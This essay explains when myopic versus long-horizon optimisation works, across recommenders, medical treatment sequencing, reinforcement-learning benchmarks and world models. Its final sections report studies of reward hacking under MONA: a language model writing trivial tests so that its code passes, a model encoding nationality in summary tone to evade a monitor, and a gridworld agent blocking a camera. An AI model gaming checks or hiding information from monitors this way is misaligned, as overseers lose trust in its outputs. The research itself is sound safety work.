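Recommender systems usually rank items by the user's predicted immediate response, such as a click, but the items that get that response may not be the ones that bring the user back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour on Pinterest that preceded a lasting increase in how often people used it. After they adjusted for how many items each person saw, clicks were associated with less sustained use later, while saves were associated with more. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that a ranker that maximizes only clicks could meet the condition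 for myopic error.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compares planning with myopic evaluation, first in simulation and then on YouTube. Its method, SlateQ, estimates the long-run value of each item in a recommended list, so it doesn't need a separate value for every possible list. In the simulation, each user has a hidden budget of time. Every item uses some of it, but satisfying items use less, so good recommendations lengthen the session.

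Random lists earned an average return of 159.2 per session. Among methods that built their lists one item at a time, myopic scoring earned 166.3, SARSA 172.1, and the better version of Q-learning 173.8. SARSA here amounts to one round of policy improvement, which was enough to capture most of Q-learning's gain over myopic scoring. When the methods instead simply took the items with the highest individual scores, SARSA earned only 168.4, while myopic scoring still earned 166.3.

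For the YouTube test, Ie and colleagues used SARSA with the simpler lists. For three weeks, they gave a small share of users recommendations based on long-run engagement and compared those users with others who had the existing ranker, which scored videos by immediate engagement. Both systems used the same network structure and inputs. The long-run system discounted later rewards by the time between visits, so a visit next week counted for less than one in an hour. It increased engagement throughout the test, but the gains were small, and the published chart's scale ends at 1.2%.

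*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from a test on 40 million users of a video platform. One policy ranked videos by the predicted chance that the user would save them. The other used Q-learning with that predicted chance as its reward and γ = 0.75, which gives a horizon of about four videos. The Q-learning policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%, the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, and saves by 3.69%. The rise in saves is the clearest evidence of myopic error, because the greedy policy chose every video for its chance of a save and still got fewer saves. The comparison may overstate Q-learning's advantage on the other two measures, because a greedy policy that also predicted watching might have done better on them.

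A company can account for later engagement without Q-learning. Wang and colleagues trained Pinterest's rankers to predict what users would do later in the session, and added those predictions to the usual scores for immediate engagement. Compared with control rankers that predicted only immediate engagement, these rankers raised the share of searches that led to a meaningful action by 0.25%, and the number of successful sessions by 0.15% for related-item recommendations and 0.14% for notifications.

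One of their earlier experiments shows that a stand-in for long-run value can easily mislead. The team penalised items that users opened and left within a second. Overall results on the home feed improved at first, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less engaged. The team then shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and activity in both groups trended upwards during a month-long test.

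*Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search* (2026) describes a month-long worldwide test of two ways to lay out search results. Both used a satisfaction signal, but one weighted the regions of the page by clicks and the other by a measure of satisfaction with the whole page. Both raised search clicks by 0.02%, and they raised short-term revenue by 0.04% and 0.05%, respectively. Long-term revenue fell by 0.001% with click-based weights and rose by 0.005% with satisfaction-based weights. The differences are statistically significant but tiny, and they concern what a system measures more than its time horizon.

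### Choosing the first of several treatments

Doctors often treat a chronic illness in stages, changing the treatment if the first one fails. A rule that picks each treatment based on the patient's history is a policy, which medical statisticians call a dynamic treatment regime. The treatment with the best initial response rate can be the wrong one to start with if it leaves poor options for patients who don't respond to it.

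An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. At the first stage, 60% of patients respond to drug A and 50% respond to drug B. Patients who do not respond then receive drug C or D, and the aim is for as many patients as possible to respond at either stage.

| First drug | First-stage response | Response to C after failure | Response to D after failure | Total with C or D at random | Total with the better of C and D |
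|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 25% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 10% | 67.5% | 80% |

A myopic doctor starts with A because it has a 10-point advantage over B in the first stage. However, the better second-stage option adds 30 points after B and only 10 after A. Starting with B and moving to C therefore helps 80% of patients, while the best sequence that starts with A helps 70%.

The last two columns correspond to Q^π and Q*. If doctors choose between C and D at random, A is still the better start, just as *take* was under the random policy. The mistake would therefore not show up in final outcomes under existing practice.

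A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, can detect this. Researchers randomly assign patients to A or B, then randomly assign those who do not respond to C or D. To analyse the results with Q-learning, they work backwards, estimating the best second treatment for each group of patients and then comparing the first treatments on the assumption that every patient will receive the best second one. Separate trials of each stage could miss what a SMART detects, because a trial of C that did not record which drug had failed earlier would average over patients who respond to C very differently.

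However, the estimate for each sequence is based on fewer patients. In a trial of 400, only about 50 would receive C after B had failed, and their estimated response rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The highest of several such estimates also tends to be too high, as in ordinary Q-learning.

Errors in estimating later effects can cancel the advantage of considering them. In the master's thesis *How Far Ahead Should One Look?*, Ritas (2023) studied a system that chooses exercises for primary-school pupils in the Netherlands. Ritas trained two reinforcement learning models on the system's past records, with horizons of 10 and 20 exercises, and compared them in a simulator with a myopic network that had chosen exercises in the real system. The myopic network produced the most learning, and shorter horizons generally did better. A myopic system can therefore beat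 one that looks further ahead, even in teaching, where one exercise affects how much a pupil gains from the next. However, the models also differed in type, so looking ahead may not have caused the worse performance.

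## When is less lookahead enough, or even better?

Looking further ahead takes more computation and relies on predictions that may be wrong, so it does not always lead to better choices.

An agent can limit its lookahead in two ways. It can give later rewards less weight by using a lower discount factor, or it can count later rewards in full but make a rough assumption about later actions, as one-round policy improvement does.

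### Improving once on random play

In the take/invest game, one round of improvement on the random policy gives the wrong answer. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) checked how often this happens in standard benchmark tasks. They collected 155 tasks without randomness: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated video games, and 33 small grid puzzles. They used a program to list every state of every task, so they could calculate exact values for the random policy and the best policy.

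In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest value under the random policy was optimal. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a neural network policy through many small adjustments, giving it five million steps to find an optimal policy for each task.

| Is it optimal to be greedy on the random policy's values? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed | Total |
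|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| No | 15 | 36 | 51 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the tasks where one round was enough and in 29% of the others.

The random policy's values can be far too low and still rank the right action first. If stepping towards a pit is a mistake for an expert, it is usually a mistake for a random player too, because both lose whatever they would have earned after falling in. The ranking goes wrong when an action, such as investing, pays off only with skilled play afterwards. The benchmark may contain fewer such actions than longer tasks would, because its episodes last 10 to 200 steps and the researchers cut some short to keep the number of states manageable. Still, a high score in most of these tasks is weak evidence that an agent looks ahead.

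### GORP and the effective horizon

To explain the pattern, Laidlaw and colleagues designed a simple algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. It settles an episode's actions one at a time:

1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. It plays each sequence m times, acting randomly afterwards until the episode ends, and averages the returns.
3. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next decision.

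For every trial, GORP restarts the episode and replays the actions it has already settled on. Because the tasks have no randomness, this always brings it back to the same state.

With k = 1, GORP improves the random policy once, using sampled returns instead of exact values. In the take/invest game it would choose *take*. With k = 2 it would also try *invest* followed by *finish*, find a return of 9, and choose *invest*. Each extra action in the sequence has the same effect as a round of value iteration that starts from the random policy's values instead of zero.

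The number of steps GORP needs depends on both k and m. If an episode has T steps and each state offers A actions, there are A^k sequences to try at each of T decisions. GORP plays each sequence m times, and each play takes T steps, so the total is T²A^k·m. Writing m as a power of A turns this into

steps needed = T² · A^H, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the lowest H at which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. An algorithm that must search whole action sequences may need about T · A^T/2 steps. GORP's step count grows exponentially with H instead of T, so it is far smaller when H is well below T.

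A task can have a long effective horizon even when k = 1 is enough. Suppose only one sequence of T actions earns a reward. The right first action still has the highest exact value under the random policy, but random play finds the reward so rarely that GORP needs an enormous m to detect this, and H is about T. If every correct action earns a point, the difference is easy to detect and H grows only with the logarithm of T. H stays just as low if all those points are awarded at the last step, because GORP's random play always continues to the end. A distant reward is therefore hard to learn from only if random play rarely shows which early actions lead to it. Potential-based shaping can shorten the effective horizon by replacing one rare reward with frequent small ones.

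The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. GORP therefore needs at most about 180 million steps to solve this task, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁵ for a task of that size. PPO and DQN (a version of Q-learning that stores values in a neural network) both solved it in under 1.5 million steps. The GORP estimate is at least a hundred times higher than what they needed, but it is far closer than the worst case.

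Across the tasks each algorithm solved, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. The best earlier formula, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed window, reached 0.69 and 0.58. The typical prediction was still wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. Calculating H also requires a complete table of the task's states, so the measure is better for explaining past results than for forecasting new ones.

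### Tasks with randomness

GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, which fails when the same action can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to such tasks in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They added randomness to the same 155 tasks by giving the agent's previous action a 25% chance of repeating at each step. In more than half of the new versions, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return, counting the lowest possible return as zero.

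The new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the return of random play from the current state and action. It then applies up to four rounds of value iteration to those predictions and chooses the action with the highest resulting value. The network can make predictions for states that were not in its training data, so SQIRL does not need to revisit the same state. PPO solved 96 of the random tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and the original GORP 26.

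SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed. Its parameters k and m were tuned separately for every task, so it would probably solve fewer without this tuning. Random play plus a few steps of lookahead is therefore enough for many of these tasks, though PPO and DQN may solve them in a different way.

### Repeated improvement on fixed data

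An agent sometimes has to learn only from existing records, for example because trying new actions on a patient or an expensive robot would be too risky. Further rounds of improvement can then make errors worse if some estimates are wrong. The take/invest game seems to favour repeated improvement, since one round was not enough to learn from records of random play that investing is better, but those records covered every action and the rewards weren't noisy.

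Suppose one action keeps the agent in the same state, and the records overstate its reward by 0.5 points. The behaviour policy takes that action a fifth of the time, and its other actions lead to states with accurate values. At γ = 0.9, the action's estimated value under the behaviour policy, Q^β, is then 0.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.61 points, too high. That may be enough for the first round of improvement to select the action. The second round then evaluates a policy that takes it every time, so the extra 0.5 points are counted at every step. The overestimate grows to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 points, which can lead the policy to steer towards this state from other states. An agent that could still act would try the action and discover its real reward, but an agent with fixed records keeps reusing the same error.

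Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) call this "iterative error exploitation" in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*. They compared one round of improvement with two repeated methods on D4RL, a public collection of records from simulated robots. One repeated method ran several full rounds, and the other alternated many small updates to the values and the policy. All three methods penalised moving too far from the behaviour policy, and the researchers tried six penalty strengths for each.

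The table gives some of the results, on a scale where random play scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" records come from a partly trained policy.

| Robot | Records | One round | Several full rounds | Many small updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
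| Hopper | Random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

One round of improvement did best on all three sets of medium records. Repeated improvement did better on random records for two of the three robots, but its best score there was only 16.3. Random records favour further rounds because they cover a wider range of actions, which makes errors smaller, and because the random policy's values are a poor guide to skilled behaviour. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium records for HalfCheetah, a small share of medium records was enough to put one round ahead.

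They also tested whether reusing the same records caused the overestimates. At various points during training with many small updates, they re-estimated the current policy's values from separate records. These estimates did not have the same upward bias, which supports their explanation. However, they still became less accurate as the policy moved away from the behaviour policy, because the records contained fewer examples of what the current policy would do. Fresh records would therefore remove only part of the problem.

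The comparison does not show that one round is better in general. It tested fairly plain versions of the repeated methods, without safeguards such as averaging several value estimates. In a small grid example, slightly changing the behaviour policy made several rounds much better than one.

### Several small actor updates

The more recent *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses "step" in a different sense, though its title suggests the same question. Many algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their long-run values. In this paper, a step is an update that moves the actor towards actions with higher estimated values, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference. It is neither a time step nor a new round of policy evaluation.

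The baseline, TD3+BC, uses the recorded actions as the reference. Choi and colleagues replaced its single actor with a chain of two to four actors. The first stays close to the recorded actions, each later actor stays close to the one before it, and only the last one controls the robot. Choi and colleagues call the total strength of these updates the "total horizon", although it does not measure how far ahead the agent looks. Both the baseline and the chains keep updating the critic as the policy changes, so neither is one-round improvement as Brandfonbrener and colleagues define it.

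On nine D4RL tasks, with four training runs per setting, the benefit of a chain depended on the total strength of the updates.

| Total strength of updates | One actor | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Medium | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| High | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The single actor did well only when the updates were weak, while the chain tolerated a much wider range. The reason is less clear. In a control experiment, the later actors in a chain of four stayed close to the first actor instead of the previous one. The original chain scored 0.73 points lower than this control on average, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. Splitting the total among four actors also makes the first one more cautious. Since the critic learns from the first actor's choices, some of the benefit may come from the critic's training.

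### A lower discount factor as protection against model error

A planner can sometimes use a lower discount factor than the one in its objective without changing its choices, even when its model is perfect. In the take/invest game, investing is the better choice at any γ above 0.4, so a planner that uses 0.5 acts just as well as one that uses 0.99. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes.

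When the model is inaccurate, planning with a γ lower than the true one can lead to better choices. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) explains that errors accumulate along a planned path, so giving less weight to distant steps reduces their effect. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) adds that a lower γ reduces overfitting, in which a flexible method fits chance patterns in its data.

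Suppose the planner knows the rewards but has to estimate the transitions from a limited sample. At γ = 0, those estimates do not affect its choices, so it can arrive at only one policy unless two actions tie. Jiang and colleagues prove that the set of policies that could be optimal, depending on the transitions, never shrinks as γ increases and, in almost any problem, eventually contains a large share of all policies. The more policies the planner chooses among, the more likely one of them is to look best only because of errors in the model.

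### How the best discount factor depends on the data

Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much return the planner can lose. It is easiest to read in terms of horizons. Let h = 1/(1−γ) be the planner's horizon, h_true the horizon of the true discount factor, and R the highest possible reward. With a chosen level of confidence,

loss ≤ R · (h_true − h) + 2R · h² · e

The term R · (h_true − h) covers the bias from planning with too short a horizon. It falls to zero when the planner uses the true γ. The term 2R · h² · e covers the error from limited data, and it rises with the square of the horizon. The factor e is

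e = √( ln(2 · S · A · N / p) / 2n )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planner's γ, p is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and n is the number of times the data include each action in each state.

The next table shows the limit for R = 1 and a true γ of 0.99 (a true horizon of 100). It uses the same e for every γ, which is nearly right because N appears only inside a logarithm.

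| Planner's γ | Horizon | Limit at e = 0.01 | Limit at e = 0.005 | Limit at e = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 92 | 91 | 90.5 |
| 0.96 | 25 | **87.5** | 81.3 | 78.1 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100 | **75** | 62.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 100 | **50** |

The lowest limit in each column is in bold. With the least data, planning with the true γ gives a limit of 200, while planning with γ = 0.96 gives 87.5. In general, the limit is lowest at a horizon of 1/(4e), if this lies between 1 and the true horizon. Since e is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data doubles the best horizon.

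The formula explains why the best γ rises with the amount of data, but it is far too conservative for choosing γ. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to problems with ten states and two actions. The formula gave the true γ of 0.99 as the best choice only when the data included more than 900,000 samples of each action in each state.

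In experiments, a longer horizon becomes useful with much less data than the formula implies. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a true γ of 0.99. The planner estimated both the rewards and the transitions from 5, 10, 20 or 50 ten-step episodes of random play. As the γ used for planning increased, the loss first fell and then rose. The best γ rose with the number of episodes, from an average of about 0.4 to about 0.65. Fifty episodes provide about 25 samples of each action in each state, and with that much data the best γ according to the formula would still be 0.

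Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a planner called UCT, which had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. In a task where a robot explores a map and collects valuable rocks, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward. The best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated futures from 5,000 to 100,000. A planner with a perfect model can therefore still look too far ahead if it samples too few futures.

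A designer who does not know how accurate a model is can choose γ by cross-validation. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the designer splits the data into three parts, plans with each candidate γ in a model built from two of them, and scores the resulting policy in a model built from the third, always using the true γ for the score. The designer repeats this for each part and picks the γ with the highest average score. This came close to the best fixed γ at every data size, although a model built from a small part of the data can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

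### Other ways to limit overfitting, and when a short horizon is safe

Arumugam and colleagues later showed that a planner can also be protected without lowering γ, by making it assume that the agent will sometimes act at random. Like SARSA's values, the resulting plans allow for random actions, so they cannot depend on a long sequence of exact moves that works only in the faulty model. Assuming a moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data grew.

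Khetarpal and colleagues studied an agent that faces a series of related tasks with little data on each. The agent combines its observations from the current task with the average of its models from earlier ones. In their tests, giving more weight to accurate prior knowledge reduced the loss and raised the best γ, even though the data from the current task stayed the same. The useful horizon therefore depends on how accurate the model is, whether that accuracy comes from current data or prior knowledge.

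The loss from a short horizon also depends on the structure of the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* examined which properties limit this loss when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended that analysis to inaccurate models. Their bound on the loss is low if actions have little effect on which state comes next, or if all states have similar values. It counts the effect of actions only in states where changing the horizon or an error in the model would change the planner's choice. A short horizon can therefore be safe even if actions have a large effect in the other states.

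Lefebvre and Durand also argue that a short horizon can be less harmful when an agent cannot see the full state. If several states look the same, the agent has to act on their average, and averages differ less than the individual states do. The argument holds only if a policy based on what the agent can see still does well in the real states.

This seems to conflict with Cooper and Velasquez's results, in which agents that had hidden facts to discover needed more lookahead. But those agents could remember test results and use them to make better guesses later. In Lefebvre and Durand's experiments, the agent acts only on its latest observation, so it has little to gain from collecting information in advance.

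### When each prediction depends on the last

Many recent planners use a neural network as their world model. To look several steps ahead, they feed each predicted state back into the network to get the next one. The network may be accurate for one step and still be inaccurate over many, because each later prediction starts from a state that already contains earlier errors.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images. The task is to move a dot through two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three trained versions of the model, whose one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. When the goal was 25 frames ahead, the more accurate versions reached it more often. When the goal was 100 frames ahead, the least accurate version did best, reaching 80% of goals within 150 steps. The two more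 accurate versions ended up farther from the goal, on average, than an agent that moved at random.

The released version of LeWorldModel reached 84% of the nearby goals within 50 steps but only 14% of the distant ones within 150. These results come from one simple environment and a single training run per version, and they do not establish why the accurate versions failed. But they show that a low one-step error is not enough to justify a long plan.

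*HaM-World* (2026) describes one way long predictions go wrong. Suppose every prediction shrinks the differences between states by 10%. After 7 steps, two states are only 48% as far apart as they should be, and after 20 steps only 12%. Different plans then seem to lead to almost the same state, so the planner can't identify the better one. Predictions can also drift outward, into states unlike any in the training data, where the estimated rewards are unreliable.

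The HaM-World model reduces both problems by building a rule from physics into part of its predicted state, and also keeps a memory of past observations. Over the three to seven steps that matter most for its planning, its prediction error was 45% of TD-MPC2's, an established model of the same type. Its average score over training on six simulated control tasks was 10.3% higher. Removing either the physics rule or the memory reduced performance, so both contribute to the gain.

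HaM-World's planner searches only a few steps ahead, but it does not ignore what happens afterwards. It scores each sequence of actions by adding up the predicted rewards and then adding a stored estimate of the last state's long-run value:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_(k−1) + γ^k · V(s_k)

If the stored values and one-step predictions were exact, searching one step ahead would find the best action, because each action's score would equal its Q* value. When neither is exact, a longer search relies more on the world model and less on the stored values, so the best search length depends on which is more accurate and can vary by state.

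## Can an agent trained to be myopic still act for the future?

Some designers want an agent to be myopic. For example, a news recommender that is rewarded for predicting clicks can improve by learning its readers' tastes or by showing articles that gradually make its readers more predictable. The second method increases reward only in later rounds, so a designer might try to prevent it by training with γ = 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this and found that some training methods still produce agents that give up reward now for more reward later.

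### A dilemma against one's own last move

The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the agent plays against its own previous action, so its reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did in the round before.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
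|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. Its net effect on the return is γ − 1/2, which is positive only if γ exceeds 1/2. In the long run, an agent that always cooperates gets a reward of 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2. A truly myopic agent (γ = 0) should still defect every time, so Krueger and colleagues count an agent as failing the test if it mostly cooperates.

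The agent cannot see its previous action. In the simplest version, its policy is one number, the probability of defecting. It adjusts this number with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely after a high reward. With γ = 0, these simple agents defected almost without exception.

### Selection among many learners

The researchers then added population-based training, a method for finding good settings such as learning rates. It trains many agents side by side. At fixed intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then makes small random changes to every agent's settings. Each agent still learned with γ = 0 and the same rewards, but in large populations with short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate.

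The outer loop compares agents by their reward in the last round of an interval, which depends on what they did in the round before. A habitual cooperator earns 0 in that round and a habitual defector earns −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Individual agents give no weight to later rewards, but selection among them favors agents whose actions increase those rewards. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

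Cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single round, which a longer timescale cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. In the next round, the copy also earns 1/2, because the previous action in its own game was to cooperate, while the original defector drops to −1/2. A round later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts copying cooperators over defectors. Each defector earns more than the cooperators only in its first round, so defection has little time to spread.

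The outer loop can therefore favour cooperation either because it measures results over a longer period or because it picks up the correlation between an agent's current habit and its previous action. The researchers tested each reason separately. When they used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximise total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one round. To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning.

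### How a habit enters the estimate

The Q-learning agent had γ = 0 and chose a random action 10% of the time. With γ = 0, its value for an action is simply the average reward it has received for that action. In 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, and the behaviour persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. It happens as follows:

1. Because the agent cannot see its previous action, it keeps only one average for cooperating and one for defecting. If its previous action were equally likely to be either, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect.
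2. The two are not equally likely, because the agent repeats its preferred action 95% of the time. While cooperating is the habit, nearly every cooperation follows another one and earns 0.
3. Occasionally a random move makes the agent defect, which earns 1/2. This raises the average for defecting, and once it is the higher of the two, defecting becomes the habit.
4. The second defection in a row earns −1/2, as does every one after it. The average for defecting soon falls below the average for cooperating, and the agent goes back to cooperating.

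Each average therefore comes largely from rounds in which that action was the habit, so it includes the habit's effect on the next reward. In the failing runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. Under the reward table, both would also be near −0.07 for an agent that cooperates 86% of the time and defects in bouts of about 2.3 rounds.

In a larger set of experiments, 10 of 30 runs failed. In all 10, the agent started with an artificial memory of having earned −1/2 for defecting, and with its "previous action" set to cooperating. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect.

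The agent fails to act myopically only because it cannot see its previous action. If it could, it would keep four averages, and defecting would be 1/2 better in both rows of the table. The problem is not Markov from the agent's point of view, because its observations leave out the previous action, which affects its reward. The agent cooperates as a far-sighted agent would, without predicting the future.

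*IID vs Myopia*, an essay by Abram Demski, describes a more general version of the problem. Demski treats a myopic agent as a series of decisions, each aimed only at its own reward. Two players who know that they reason alike may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent's successive decisions could do the same. The agent would then get the gains that a far-sighted agent gets, and would no longer be myopic in any useful sense. A designer who wants myopia therefore has to choose both a reward that ignores the future and a decision procedure that prevents this cooperation.

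### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They train several agents, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every agent to another copy after each round. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then raises the score of the next agent in that environment instead of its own, so the outer loop is less likely to copy cooperators. Swapping also breaks the link between an agent's habit and the previous action in its current copy.

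With swapping, every Q-learning run passed the test. Cooperation under population-based training fell to nearly the level of the plain learners, although agents in populations of ten with one-round intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see visit more often. The recommender learns only to predict the next click. Adding population-based training made its predictions improve faster, but it also changed readers' interests further and changed the mix of readers faster. Context swapping did little to reduce these changes, and it made learning harder for recommenders without population-based training. This is probably because the copies of the environment come to have different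 audiences, so a recommender that keeps moving between them needs different predictions in each one.

### Adding an overseer's foresight

A fully myopic agent is of little use in a task whose early steps earn no reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way to train such an agent to work towards distant goals. MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designer would reject if they understood it. It targets hacks that need at least two steps, such as disabling a check and then exploiting its absence.

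An ordinary agent learns the value of the next state from the rewards that follow. MONA replaces that value with an overseer's judgement:

score = r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A(s, a) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a hand-written rule. Training maximises this score one step at a time, so a reward that arrives later never reinforces an earlier action. As with potential-based shaping, the immediate score contains information about the future, but here that information comes from the overseer's predictions.

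Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected value of the next state under the best policy, the agent is optimal. If approval equals the value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. This second case is one round of policy improvement, so the agent can still miss actions, such as investing, that pay off only if the later play is better than the expert's.

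Training with MONA gives an agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but the agent can still get more reward by making its current step look better to the overseer than it is. MONA therefore doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another copy of the model scored for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers trained it on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also let the reward for the program reinforce the choice of tests.

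Over ten runs, the model learned under ordinary training to write correct but trivial tests, often all with the same answer, so a program could pass them without solving the problem. This model earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality tests it had not written.

If the first step's reward depended only on correctness, a trivial test would score as well as a thorough one, yet the MONA model did not write trivial tests too. MONA's co-developer David Lindner suspects that the scoring model also gave higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions did not mention thoroughness (Filan, 2025). The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The result therefore probably depends on both myopia and an overseer who gives slightly better marks to honest work.

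The second test used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

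Ordinary training pushed the score above 0.4, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For one Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the summary described the same figures as a worrying margin. Changing nationalities in this way across the data sharply lowered the ordinary model's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the changes had no effect on its score.

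The third test, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The researchers based the approval on the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and stops. Blocking the camera wouldn't increase the reward that policy earns, so the approval gives the agent no reason to do it.

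This environment was small enough that the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the training optimised, from 1 to the full 50. With accurate approval, one step was enough for the intended behaviour, and longer horizons led to more hacking. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed at the task, and agents with long ones still hacked. Horizons of roughly five to fifteen steps worked, by Lindner's estimate. Random errors are a mild test, though. Lindner told Filan that an overseer with a consistent bias towards the first steps of a hack could do more damage.

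### Approval that depends on results

MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on what actually happens after the action. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval for that summary. Although the model was trained on one step at a time, it again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen copy to the rewarded decision and so raised the summary's approval.

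How the overseer judges steps therefore matters as much as the agent's horizon. The safest overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task without the agent. A less strict one predicts how useful the step will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish and works backwards from the final reward, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

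*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) tried replacing the exact approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to a hack, and the difference between these probabilities served as the approval. The table compares the best of these runs with results Heath calculated from the original team's released data.

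| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance to hack by pushing in two. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

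### The dispute over myopic training

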